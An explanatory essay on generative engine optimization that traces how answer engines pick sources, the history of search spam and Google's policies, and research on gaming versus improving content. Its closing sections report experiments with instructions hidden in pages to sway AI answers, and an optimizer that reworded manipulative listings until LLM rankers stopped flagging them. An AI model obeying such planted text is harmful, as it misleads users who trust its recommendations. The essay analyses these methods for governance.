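# When improving the sources an AI cites becomes manipulating the AI

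## How an answer engine chooses its sources

An answer engine takes a question in ordinary language, searches for relevant documents, and writes an answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages it used. ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results all work this way. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched at the time of the question instead of relying only on what it learned in training. In May 2026, Google said AI Overviews alone reached more than 2.5 billion users (Fortune, 2026).

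Answer engines base their answers on pages written by other people, so anyone who changes those pages can change the answers. Website owners have long practised search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing pages or links so that search engines rank them higher. Its newer counterpart, generative engine optimization (GEO), means changing content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it more often.

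Suppose that someone asks an answer engine, "Which antivirus program should I buy?" Suppose also that the owner of a small review site has a page comparing antivirus programs, and would like that page to shape the answer. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, a test environment for GEO, write the path from question to answer as one nested function:

A = G(q, F(q, R_k(q, D)))

A retriever R compares the question q with a collection of documents D and returns the k best candidates. A reranker F reorders them, and a generator G, the language model, writes the answer A from the top-ranked candidates. Commercial systems first use a model to turn the question into search queries, and they may repeat the process several times before they answer.

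### Writing the search queries

An engine rarely searches for the words the user typed. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and follow up with narrower queries after seeing the first results. The query can also include the user's approximate location and facts that ChatGPT has saved from earlier conversations. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. Anthropic says Claude also decides whether to search.

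For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent during live answers between March and July 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant, a setting for quick replies, issued about 1.5 queries per answer and never searched for the user's exact words in 1,600 runs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the researchers could observe on only 30 questions, issued almost 12 queries over about three rounds, and more than half of the later queries restricted the search to a particular website. The model ran another round of searches in 74% of runs on requests for a recommendation, compared with 11% on simple factual lookups. The antivirus question is a request for a recommendation, so a slower model might search first for antivirus comparisons, then for laboratory test results, then for the price of one product on its maker's site.

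The owner of the review site has almost no control over any of this. Outsiders can't see the queries, which change from one answer to the next. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly sent 651 questions about US home internet to the small GPT model behind the ChatGPT answers they had collected, and found that the queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by less than 3%. An outsider can only guess at the likely queries and write a page that would suit many of them.

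Well-known brands have an advantage at this stage, though. More than a quarter of the queries contained a brand that the user had not named. The model wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases if it would have recommended that brand without searching, and in 11% of cases otherwise. A well-known antivirus program may therefore get its own search, and editing a web page will not quickly get one for an unknown program.

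### Finding candidates in the index

The queries go to an index, a store of pages that a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) has already copied. The site owner controls whether a page is there to find. OpenAI requires a site to allow its search crawler. Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. The site must also be included in Google's generative features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Meeting these conditions only makes a page eligible, and OpenAI does not guarantee placement.

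Retrievers match pages to queries in two main ways. Lexical methods such as BM25 count shared words, give more weight to rare ones and discount long documents. Embedding methods turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings, and measure the distance between them. Page writers have some influence over both scores because they choose the words. A page titled "Antivirus programs compared: price, detection, speed" will match more of the likely queries than one titled "Our thoughts on staying safe".

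A page's own properties have a small influence on how often ChatGPT cites it. When Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, fourteen such properties, including length, age and match with the questions, explained 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited a page. How often ChatGPT's own search returned the page, and how high it ranked there, explained 32%. The rest of the ranking formula is secret, and Google rankings are a poor guide to it. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% did not appear in Google's first 50 results for the same queries. Google tells site owners that AI Overviews and its conversational AI Mode rely on its core ranking systems, which ought to make ordinary SEO a better guide for those products. But when Chen and Koudas tested Gemini with Google Search through its programming interface, 93% of the pages it cited were also outside Google's top 50. That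 version of Gemini is a different product from AI Overviews and AI Mode, so Google's statement and this result can both be true, but a site owner would be unwise to rely on either.

The results also vary a lot by chance. Jiang and colleagues asked each question 20 times, and with GPT-5.5 Instant about 45% of the candidate pages turned up in only one run. Someone outside the company who improves a page therefore changes how often it appears in answers, but cannot control what a particular user will see.

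A company with a weak website can write on other people's sites instead. Answer engines retrieve user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages that members of the public can write to, such as forum threads and wikis. Google states that its generative features can show what people say about products in blogs, videos and forum discussions. An antivirus maker whose own pages never surface can post in a forum thread that answer engines already retrieve.

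### Selecting a few

A retriever has to search an enormous collection, so it must be fast and therefore crude. The reranker has only a short list to reorder, so it can compare the query closely with each passage. Only the passages it ranks highest reach the language model.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the governance of GEO, that with a hard cutoff, a tiny change in a page's score usually has no effect, but at the boundary it adds or removes the page. Kim and colleagues saw this in their test environment, which passed ten candidates to the generator. After they rewrote pages to make them more visible, 5.8% of the pages slipped from tenth place to eleventh and dropped out of the material for the answer. The wording of the user's question can matter as much as the wording of the page. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models,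 then reworded them slightly and asked again. For the Gemini models, every rewording changed the set of websites cited.

Some systems filter search results further. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude can write and run code that discards irrelevant results before they enter the model's context, the text available to it when it answers. At this stage, site owners can influence little beyond how directly a passage addresses a likely question. They can't control where the cutoff falls or the quality of competing pages.

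### Writing the answer

The model now has the question and a handful of passages, and it uses them unevenly. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. Jiang and colleagues, who also counted supporting pages attached to a cited reference, found about 6.5 citations from 23 main candidates for GPT-5.5 Instant. In the replay, ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first but only 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Some of that gap comes from the order of the pages rather than their merit. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources per question and rotated the order. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position.

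The site owner can still affect the words the model reads. The owner can't control the order of the sources, the company's standing instructions to the model, or the model's existing associations with a product. Those associations can be strong. Chen and Koudas gave the models invented line-ups of products with fixed descriptions and stated in the prompt that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

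Promotion can succeed by earning a citation, which is a link to a source, or a mention, which names the promoted thing in the text of the answer. The two are often confused, but either can occur without the other. The review site wants citations because they bring visitors. The antivirus maker wants mentions and may not care which page supplies them. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited in the replay were pages its search had returned, so a page has to be retrieved to be cited. But when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named the brand. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes how often an engine selects a page from how much the page appears to influence the answer, and notes earlier findings that a cited source can fail to support the claim it is attached to.

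### Retrieval and training data

The unsupported mentions presumably come from training. A language model learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and a brand that appears there often and in a good light may be mentioned favourably in answers even when no search takes place. This is a second way a page can influence an answer, besides being found in a search.

Influence through training is slow because the company trains the model on text collected up to some date, and anything published later has to wait for another round of training. It is also hard to trace, because one page's contribution mixes with that of millions of others in the model's parameters, and deleting the page does not remove its contribution from the model. Influence through retrieval begins as soon as a crawler has fetched the new version of a page, which may take hours or days. It can be traced to a specific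 page, which a reader or an auditor can open. If the owner corrects the page, or the engine stops using it, later answers change accordingly.

Even here, users can trace only part of the answer, because they see the three pages cited but not the other 23 consulted, any of which may have influenced the wording. The two routes also affect each other. Brands a model learned in training get into its search queries, and a page written to appear in search results may later end up in training data.

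Retrieval seems to matter most when a model has little information from training. Chen and Koudas repeated their study on a market of small business-software vendors about which ChatGPT's model had little information. When a cited third-party page named a vendor, the odds that the answer also named it were almost 40 times as high, compared with about 4 times as high for big internet providers. These are associations, and vendors with good press may differ in other ways. Still, a new antivirus vendor, real or invented, has more to gain from one well-placed page than a household name does.

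### Who wants to change the sources

Companies have an obvious motive to influence what answer engines recommend. Wen and colleagues describe a chair retailer that hires a generative engine optimization (GEO) firm so that its chairs appear when a user asks an answer engine for the best office chair. The user wants neutral advice, the platform wants to give a good answer, and the retailer wants sales. Firms such as Profound and AirOps already sell such services and track how often answer engines mention or cite a client.

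But the antivirus question would interest other people too. A national cybersecurity agency may want its warning about an unsafe program to reach buyers before they pay. Privacy campaigners may want the answer to cover what a program does with its users' data. A government may want foreigners to trust software from its own industry, or to distrust a rival's. Volunteers who maintain a wiki article on antivirus software may only want the article, and whatever an engine draws from it, to be accurate. All of them will use some of the same methods, such as writing clearly, matching the questions people ask, and putting the information where engines look.

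### Two edits to one page

The owner of the review site is considering two changes to the comparison page. The first adds that one popular program doubles in price after the first year, with a link to the maker's price list. This is true, and a buyer would want to know it. The second adds a warm recommendation of the same program from "a reader who has used it for six years". That reader doesn't exist; the program's maker wrote the recommendation and asked the owner to run it.

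Suppose each edit, made on its own, raises the page's chance of being cited by the same amount, say from 10% to 15%. This could happen in the pipeline, since both edits add specific text about a named product, and that text fits the likely queries. A GEO firm's tracking software would record the same gain for each.

Wen and colleagues point out that honest and malicious practitioners both pursue visibility but accept different constraints. Google recommends something like the first edit in its guide, which tells site owners to keep important information accurate and up to date. On the second kind, Google writes that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". That is a claim about whether the trick works, and we have assumed here that it does.

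The effect on the engine therefore cannot distinguish the first edit, an improvement, from the second, a manipulation. The difference might lie in whether what the owner added is true, whether it helps the reader, what the owner meant to achieve, whether the maker's role was hidden, or whether the owner pretended that a second, independent person had spoken. These features usually occur together, which makes the two edits easy to tell apart. Cases are harder when only some are present, as when a planted endorsement is accurate or fifty real customers post honest praise because the maker asked them to. Which of these features makes an edit manipulative, and who, if anyone, should enforce that distinction inside the engine?

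## Where search engines drew the line on spam

Search engines have had to tell improvement from manipulation since the 1990s. They call the manipulation search spam, which covers techniques intended to deceive users or to obtain a rank that the content does not merit. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated in *Web Spam Taxonomy* that 10 to 15% of the web's content was spam. Figures from their three samples, taken in 2002 and 2003, ranged from 7% to 18%, perhaps partly because people disagreed about what counted as spam.

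The oldest spam exploited word matching. Suppose an engine scores a page by the share of its words that match the search term and gives rare terms more weight. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of the 40 documents in the collection, the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. The page's author could double the score to 4 by using "apple" for 12 of the 30 words, without making the page any better as a source about apples.

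PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders built their search engine on, ranks a page using the links to it from other people's pages, which the page's owner does not write.

### PageRank and the link farm

A page has a high PageRank if pages with a high PageRank link to it:

r(p) = c · Σ r(q)/out(q) + (1 − c)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. The number of links on q is out(q), N is the number of pages on the web, and c is a damping factor, usually 0.85. At that value, each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives a small baseline score, (1 − c)/N, even if no page links to it. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average score is 1/N.

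Suppose that an antivirus maker wants its sales page to rank higher. It sets up k extra pages that link only to the sales page, and the sales page links back to all of them and to nothing else. Let t be the score of the sales page, b the score of each extra page, and λ the score flowing in from outside. Then:

b = c·t/k + (1 − c)/N

t = λ + c·k·b + (1 − c)/N

Putting the first equation into the second gives t = λ + c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N. Now move c²t to the left and divide by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c):

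t = λ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85, 1,000 extra pages and no links from outside, the sales page scores about 460 times as high as the average page (851/1.85). Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other way of linking the same pages gives the sales page a higher score. They called such a structure a link spam farm.

Each extra page in the farm receives a baseline score just for existing and passes most of it to the target. The return links then recycle the target's own score, which multiplies the total by 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6. Without them, the target would score only 128 times the average. The same factor multiplies the score from genuine outside links, so a farm owner has good reason to seek them.

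Two link farm owners can raise their target pages' scores by cooperating. Suppose each has 1,000 extra pages linking to one target. If both remove the links from their target back to the extra pages and link the two targets to each other, each target's score rises from about 460 to 851 times the average, without either owner adding a page.

This calculation does not depend on what the target page contains, so a careful comparison of antivirus programs would gain exactly as much from the farm as a worthless page would. PageRank also counts the links from a thousand pages separately, even if one person owns all the pages.

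### Rank that a page does not deserve

In their taxonomy, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined spamming as any deliberate action meant to win a page more relevance or importance than its "true value" justifies. By this definition, a link farm is spam even when the page it promotes is good, because it raises the page's rank without improving the page. They accepted that some SEO practitioners help authors write clear, well-structured pages, but concluded that most engage in spamming. Some practitioners used a more convenient definition that counted only making a page rank for queries unrelated to its topic. Under that definition, using a link farm to raise an antivirus page's rank for antivirus queries is not spam.

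The researchers' definition seems closer to what users want from a search engine, but it is hard to apply because an engine can't observe a page's true value. If it could, it would rank by that value and would not need PageRank. The rest of the taxonomy therefore sorts spam by technique, and its main division is between boosting and hiding.

Boosting techniques raise a page's score by means such as repeating search terms, planting links in blog comments and wikis, and buying a lapsed domain that other sites still link to. A useful page can also be part of a spam operation. In the boosting technique called a honey pot, a page offers something like copies of software documentation so that people link to it in good faith, and its own links then pass the score on to a spam page.

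Hiding techniques, such as white text on a white background, keep people from noticing the boosting but add nothing to the score themselves. In cloaking, another hiding technique, a website sends one page to the search engine's crawler and a different page to human visitors. Hiding is good evidence of a bad purpose, since few people hide what they expect others to approve of, but it is not conclusive. Some sites sent crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought search engines might even welcome this.

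### Trust that starts from a few known sites

The baseline makes link farms work, and TrustRank takes it away from them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run PageRank with every link reversed. This gives high scores to pages from which one can reach many others, and these are the best candidates for inspection.
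2. Have a human expert inspect the top candidates and mark each as good or bad.
3. Divide the whole baseline equally among the good ones, called seeds, and give every other page a baseline of zero.
4. Run PageRank again with the new baseline. Trust now flows outward from the seeds, loses 15% at each step, and splits among the links on each page.

In their worked example, a web of seven pages, the expert inspects three and marks pages 2 and 4 as good and page 5 as bad. After 20 rounds, pages 2 and 4 have the highest scores, 0.18 and 0.15, and two of the three bad pages have 0.05 each. The algorithm makes two mistakes. Page 5 scores 0.13, despite being marked bad, because page 4 links to it. Page 1 is good but scores zero because no page links to it.

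Setting the baseline to zero in the link-farm formula leaves only the first term, λ/(1 − c²). A thousand extra pages then have no value unless a trusted site links to the farm, directly or through other sites.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the index of AltaVista, then a leading search engine. In the first step, the sites with the best reversed scores included many copies of a well-known web directory, which spammers had made to exploit its links. The researchers therefore kept only candidates that a major directory listed, inspected 1,250 of them and chose 178 as seeds, all controlled by an identifiable institution or company. They then checked a separate sample by hand. Almost 20% of the sampled sites from the 665 ranked just below the top 86 by PageRank were spam, while the five highest of the 17 TrustRank groups contained virtually none.

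TrustRank put new sites at a disadvantage. No other site linked to about 13 million of the 31 million sites, so these all scored zero, and TrustRank could not distinguish honest new sites from spam among them. The method uses links from the seed sites to determine which sites deserve to rank, so it favours established sites.

Detecting link farms directly has a different weakness, which is that it can flag innocent sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported that one method flagged about 25,000 sites, of which roughly 95% really were targets of large farms. That method compares a site's ordinary score with the score it gets when only known good sites have a baseline. But they warned that another method, which looks for tightly linked groups, would also flag bloggers who often refer to one another, because their links can form the same pattern as a farm's.

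### Ignoring links and punishing sites

If a page's score can come only from trusted sites, spammers will try to get links on those sites. Blogs were an easy target because anyone could leave a comment containing a link. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced nofollow, a label in a link's code that keeps search engines from giving the linked page credit for that link. Google stressed that the label only removed this credit and was not a vote against anyone.

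Mishne, Carmel and Lempel raised doubts almost at once, in a paper in Davison's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005). They worried that the label would weaken the links that held the blogging community together and that website owners might abuse it. Yahoo had announced its support on its search blog, which did not use the label. Years later, Search Engine Land concluded in *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* that the label had not prevented comment spam and that blogs with open comments had become rare. This is not too surprising, since posting comments by machine costs almost nothing and spammers can post everywhere to profit from the links that are unlabelled.

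Mishne and his colleagues also argued that spam is a property of links, not pages, since an online shop can have honest links and spam links at the same time. J.C. Penney, a large American department store chain, later became a famous example. In *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011), David Segal of the New York Times reported that the company had ranked at or near the top of Google for months, through the Christmas season, for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An expert the newspaper consulted found links to the store on some 2,000 pages, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Google confirmed that the links broke its rules and manually demoted the store, which fell from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" within about two hours. J.C. Penney said it had not authorised the links, and dismissed its search consultants.

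J.C. Penney did sell dresses, so a shopper who clicked the first result reached a useful page and may have been happy with what they bought. If the links were wrong, it was because they made it look as if hundreds of unconnected websites had chosen to recommend the store, and because they pushed down competitors that had not bought such recommendations.

Google's two best-known updates dealt with the two problems separately. Panda, launched later that month, lowered the rankings of sites with thin or copied content. Penguin, launched in April 2012, targeted unnatural links. Detection took a long time to mature. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, traces it from early manual penalties through Penguin to December 2022, when Google began using its SpamBrain system against link spam.

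Over those years Google also shifted from punishing sites for spammy links toward ignoring, or discounting, the links. Google says that when a link spam update removes the effect of spammy links, the site permanently loses any benefit they gave. Discounting has an advantage over punishment when nobody can be sure who placed a link, because punishment would give companies a reason to buy bad links for their rivals. But a spammer whose links are discounted loses little beyond the money and effort spent on them.

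### The tests in Google's spam policies

Google once defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems in order to rank highly. Its current policies refer to "techniques" instead of content, which fits the J.C. Penney case better. The policies list more than a dozen practices, and most of the rules depend on four tests.

Almost all of these spam definitions mention purpose. Link spam means creating links "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings", and scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly for that reason and not to help users. The word "primarily" matters because almost everyone who publishes a commercial page hopes it will rank, so a rule against wanting to rank would ban most of the commercial web. Some definitions that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina found online came close to such a rule, counting as spam any change made solely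 because search engines exist. Those definitions would cover structured data, which is code that describes a page to machines, even though Google advises site owners to keep using it.

Google's reviewers have to infer a page's purpose. The fullest guidance covers third-party content that a site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well. Google now enforces this policy differently in Europe. Reviewers look at whether the page matches the rest of the site in design and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. Google says that none of these factors is necessary or sufficient. It would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business publication's site if the article copied a marketplace's text and readers could not reach it from any menu. It would probably leave alone a news site's cooking section by a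 named freelancer, with original interviews and clearly marked affiliate links, which earn the site a commission. Both pages exist partly to make money from links, but only the cooking section was made for the site's own readers and carries its author's name.

A second test is whether a site conceals something from human readers. Google bans text in the background colour, text at zero size and cloaking. It allows folding menus, descriptions that only screen readers pick up, and paywalls, provided that its crawler sees what a paying reader would see. Text may therefore be invisible to most visitors as long as it is there for some of them. Google also bans creating multiple sites to hide that their content was mass-produced, even though every page may be visible and only the connection between them hidden.

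The third test is added value. A page that copies a shop's product descriptions and adds affiliate links fails, while a page with original reviews, rigorous testing or price comparisons passes. Value here depends on what else is on the web, so an accurate page can fail because it repeats what other pages offer.

Google's rules are most precise about payment. Buying a link to improve ranking is spam, and so is sending someone a product in exchange for a post with a link. But Google accepts that paid links are a normal part of advertising, and permits them if the code labels them "nofollow" or the newer "sponsored". A company may therefore pay for a link to reach readers, but not to raise its ranking. The label discloses the payment to the search engine and doesn't have to be visible to readers.

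Google's spam policies prohibit scams, including deliberately false information about a business, but they have no general rule that a page must be correct. For example, an original, sincere comparison of antivirus programs is not spam just because it is wrong.

These tests only partly cover the invented reader who recommends an antivirus program after "six years" of use. Google's general definition of spam applies, because the owner is trying to deceive users, but none of the named practices fits the case well. The recommendation is in plain view, so the rules on hidden text do not apply, and if it contains no link, neither do the rules on paid links. The closest match is a guideline on fake and undisclosed incentivised reviews, which Google added in July 2026, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. That guideline is in the instructions for review snippets, the review extracts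 that can appear with a search result. The spam rules developed around links and hidden text, and they cover invented people less fully.

### The extension to AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google made clear that its spam policies also cover generative AI responses in its search engine. The change was one sentence long. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the definition of spam had previously referred to deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly". It now refers to "featuring content prominently" and gives two examples: manipulating rankings and attempting to manipulate generative AI responses. Google described this as a clarification that the policies apply to all of Google Search.

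The broader wording matters because a page can influence an answer engine's output without ranking first. The model may repeat a sentence from the page ranked eighth and use nothing from the page ranked first. Under the old wording, the owner of the eighth-ranked page could have argued that nobody had manipulated a ranking.

Google left the rules beneath the definition unchanged. It still describes cloaking, link spam and scaled content abuse in terms of search rankings, and still penalizes them with a lower rank or removal from results. In a companion guide published the same day, Google goes slightly further, saying that making separate pages for every possible variation of a query, primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses, counts as scaled content abuse.

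The phrase "inauthentic mentions" appears in the same guide but not in Google's spam policies, although PPC Land lists such mentions among the practices the policies prohibit. Google's staff have been slightly more definite in person. Search Engine Roundtable reports an attendee's account in which two Google employees compared buying mentions with buying links, which Google's systems detect and ignore.

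The extension also covers only Google Search. A company that plants pages to influence ChatGPT or Perplexity breaks no Google policy unless it is also trying to influence Google. In practice, the same page will often influence both Google and the chatbots.

### When the list becomes one answer

Much of this history applies to answer engines. The method behind link farms can fool any system that adds up support from many pages and ignores who owns them. An engine that treated ten pages repeating a claim as ten confirmations would have PageRank's weakness, even if no links were involved. Starting from trusted sources would help, but it would again put newcomers at a disadvantage, such as the new antivirus vendor with a good product and no press.

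The comparison between links and mentions is less reassuring than Google's staff made it sound, because a mention is harder to ignore. An engine can ignore a link by leaving one number out of a sum. A link's code also has a place for a label, while a sentence praising a product does not. If a maker pays a blogger to name its program without linking to it, the engine has no ranking credit to remove. A visible note saying "sponsored" helps only if the engine retrieves it along with the praise and the model takes it into account. To ignore the mention, the engine has to leave out the passage or rely on the model to disregard it.

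Language models have one advantage over PageRank because they can analyze a page's text, while PageRank uses only links. A model might detect that a glowing review contains no specific details, or that five supposedly separate reviews share the same odd phrase.

But if an answer engine misses the manipulation, the user is worse off than with a list of search results. Someone who searched for "dresses" in January 2011 saw J.C. Penney first and other shops below it, each with its own name and link. Many people never looked beyond the first few results, but a shopper who found the first one unconvincing could try the next. Someone who asks an answer engine for an antivirus program may get a paragraph recommending one, with links to only a few of the pages the engine consulted. They can't see which programs a planted page has pushed out, so they have less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

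Outsiders also have a harder time spotting manipulation in AI answers than in search results. Anyone who searched Google for "dresses" that winter could see roughly the same ranking and wonder why a department store dominated it, which is how a newspaper came to investigate. AI answers change from one run to the next, so a planted recommendation can reach thousands of buyers and still not appear when a journalist asks the same question.

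## Improving a page versus gaming the selector

The simplest way to tell the two edits to the antivirus page apart is to ask whether each one improves the page. On this view, people may influence an answer engine as much as they like, as long as they do it by improving what it reads.

Let y be a page's true quality, for instance the share of readers who choose a suitable program after reading it. Let x be the features an engine can observe, such as words, headings, figures and links, and let s(x) be the score the engine uses to decide whether to select the page. An edit is an improvement if it raises y, and gaming if it raises s without changing y. An edit can also raise s while lowering y, which is worse than gaming. Finally, an edit can raise y while lowering s, so that the author's page scores lower for being better.

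### Why the engine needs to know causes

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players. Jury designs a classifier, and Contestant then changes his own features, at some expense or effort, to get a better result. Jury tries to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features, so every change counts as gaming. That assumption fits a loan applicant who opens extra bank accounts to look solvent, but not one who pays off a debt and actually becomes a better risk.

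Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, allowed for both kinds of change. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better engineers. If skilled people merely tend to contribute, it gets the same engineers with longer records. In both worlds, past data would show that contributors are more skilled. Miller and his colleagues define the improvement that a decision rule f encourages as:

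I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" says a rule encourages improvement if people's average quality would rise when they changed their features in response to it, and encourages gaming otherwise. Because this test is counterfactual, it depends on cause and effect. The paper proves that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which.

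Suppose the owner of the antivirus page replaces "scans quickly" with "scanned our test drive in 14 minutes, against an average of 22". This improves the page if the owner ran the test, but makes it worse if the owner made up the numbers, because readers will trust a measurement that never took place. The text is the same in both cases, so x and s(x) are also the same, and no score based on the text alone can distinguish them.

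Past data can also mislead the engine. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful and print test figures. Their pages lead 70% of readers to a suitable program. The careless half print no figures, and their pages succeed with 50% of readers. An engine that learns from this data starts to favor pages with figures, so the careless reviewers add some. If figures do nothing by themselves, pages with figures now succeed with 60% of readers on average, the same as pages overall, and favoring them no longer helps readers. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. To find out beforehand whether figures help, someone would have to add real ones to a random half of the pages and see what readers chose.

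A feature that doesn't cause quality can still encourage it if the easiest way to get the feature is to do the work. Miller and his colleagues give an example that fits web pages well. Let a₁ be the extra testing a reviewer does and a₂ the extra figures the reviewer prints. Only testing raises quality, and the engine rewards only figures. Suppose that the total cost is:

½a₁² − ½a₁a₂ + ⅝a₂²

The middle term is negative because testing the programs makes figures easier to produce. The reviewer maximizes a₂ minus this cost, which gives a₁ = ½ and a₂ = 1, so quality rises by half a unit. Now suppose a language model can write plausible figures just as easily for someone who has tested nothing. The middle term disappears, and with a cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂² the best choice is a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1. The reviewer's score rises by as much as before, but quality does not rise.

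In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) found a related limit. If people can improve their visible features more by shifting effort away from the work an evaluator wants, no decision rule will get them to do that work. An engine that judges pages only by how well tested they look will therefore have trouble rewarding actual testing once faking it takes less effort.

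### Experiments that measured only visibility

The first GEO experiments measured s, not y. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) assembled 10,000 questions and gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results for each. They picked one of the five at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and compared the answers. Their main measure was the page's share of the answer, based on the number of words in sentences that cite the page, with a weight that shrinks exponentially for later sentences.

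An untouched page averaged a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and smoothing the prose to 24.7%, while repeating keywords from the question lowered it to 17.7%. The relative gain from quotations, about 41%, is the main source of the popular claim that GEO raises visibility by up to 40%.

The statistics method told the model to replace qualitative discussion with numbers wherever possible. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, points out that the method did not strongly require these additions to be true. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-3.5 favored better evidence or just more numbers. Because the five shares add up to 100%, any page's gain also reduced the share left for the others. With the method that adds citations, the fifth-place source gained 115% and the first-place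 source lost 30%.

Later researchers doubted the size of the gains too. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticizes the lack of confidence intervals and reports that intervals 5 to 7 percentage points wide are common for a similar measure on OpenAI's SearchGPT. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) objects that the benchmark pairs each page with one question, so a gain might come from fitting that question's wording. A page that fits the wording better without giving the reader any more information is a clear case of gaming. According to Martinez, a later benchmark, C-SEO Bench, found a significant gain in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area.

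### More visibility with the same answer quality

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, measured answer quality as well as visibility. For each question, their system, AutoGEO, takes the two pages whose visibility differs most and asks a language model to explain the difference. It merges the explanations into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively, and rewrites pages to follow them. The researchers report an average visibility gain of 36%.

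The gain was much larger on research questions answered by Gemini, where the rewritten page's share rose from 20% to 44%. Two attacks that hid instructions to the engine in the page reached only 31%. The attacks also made the answers slightly worse, while AutoGEO made them slightly better. Coverage of the key points, for example, rose from 40.3% to 42.4% with AutoGEO and fell to 39.0% and 38.1% with the attacks. Wu and his colleagues concluded that AutoGEO cooperates with the engine because it raises visibility while preserving the usefulness of answers. That conclusion is too broad, because when Claude answered the same questions, AutoGEO lowered precision, one of their two measures of whether answers are faithful to their sources, from 96.5% to 85.0%.

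Even the Gemini result is awkward for a quality test. The page more than doubled its share of an answer that barely improved, and we defined gaming as raising s while leaving y unchanged. Users were no worse off, but the other four pages lost about 30% of their combined share. However, AutoGEO measured the quality of the answer, not of the page. A rewrite could make one page much clearer without improving an answer that already had four other sources to draw on.

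### Gains under a simple defence

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that, under a simple defence, the gains from GEO reflect "genuine content improvement". They paired each of 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable products with ten Amazon listings. Five language models ranked the listings before and after one was rewritten.

Most of the usual advice failed. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, an advertising style lowered a listing by between one and just over two places, and 11 of 15 handwritten strategies did worse than a one-sentence request to make the listing rank higher. The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise each strategy based on the results, which improved 63 of the 75 combinations of strategy and ranking model. The 15 strategies started out very different but became similar after revision, with instructions to keep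 the facts, use buyers' likely words and make the text easy to scan.

Bagga and colleagues tried 14 manipulative strategies, including invented reviews, fake awards and planted commands. As a defence, the ranking models were instructed to demote manipulative descriptions and list questionable products. In general, the more often the models flagged a strategy, the worse its listings ranked. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks.

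The researchers next told their optimizer to raise a listing's rank without attracting flags. One strategy initially used extreme superlatives. The models flagged it every time, and it lowered the listing by 4.1 places with GPT-5. After six rounds of revision, the models flagged it less than 8% of the time, and it raised the listing by half a place. The manipulative strategies had shifted towards instructions such as using a "neutral and trustworthy tone".

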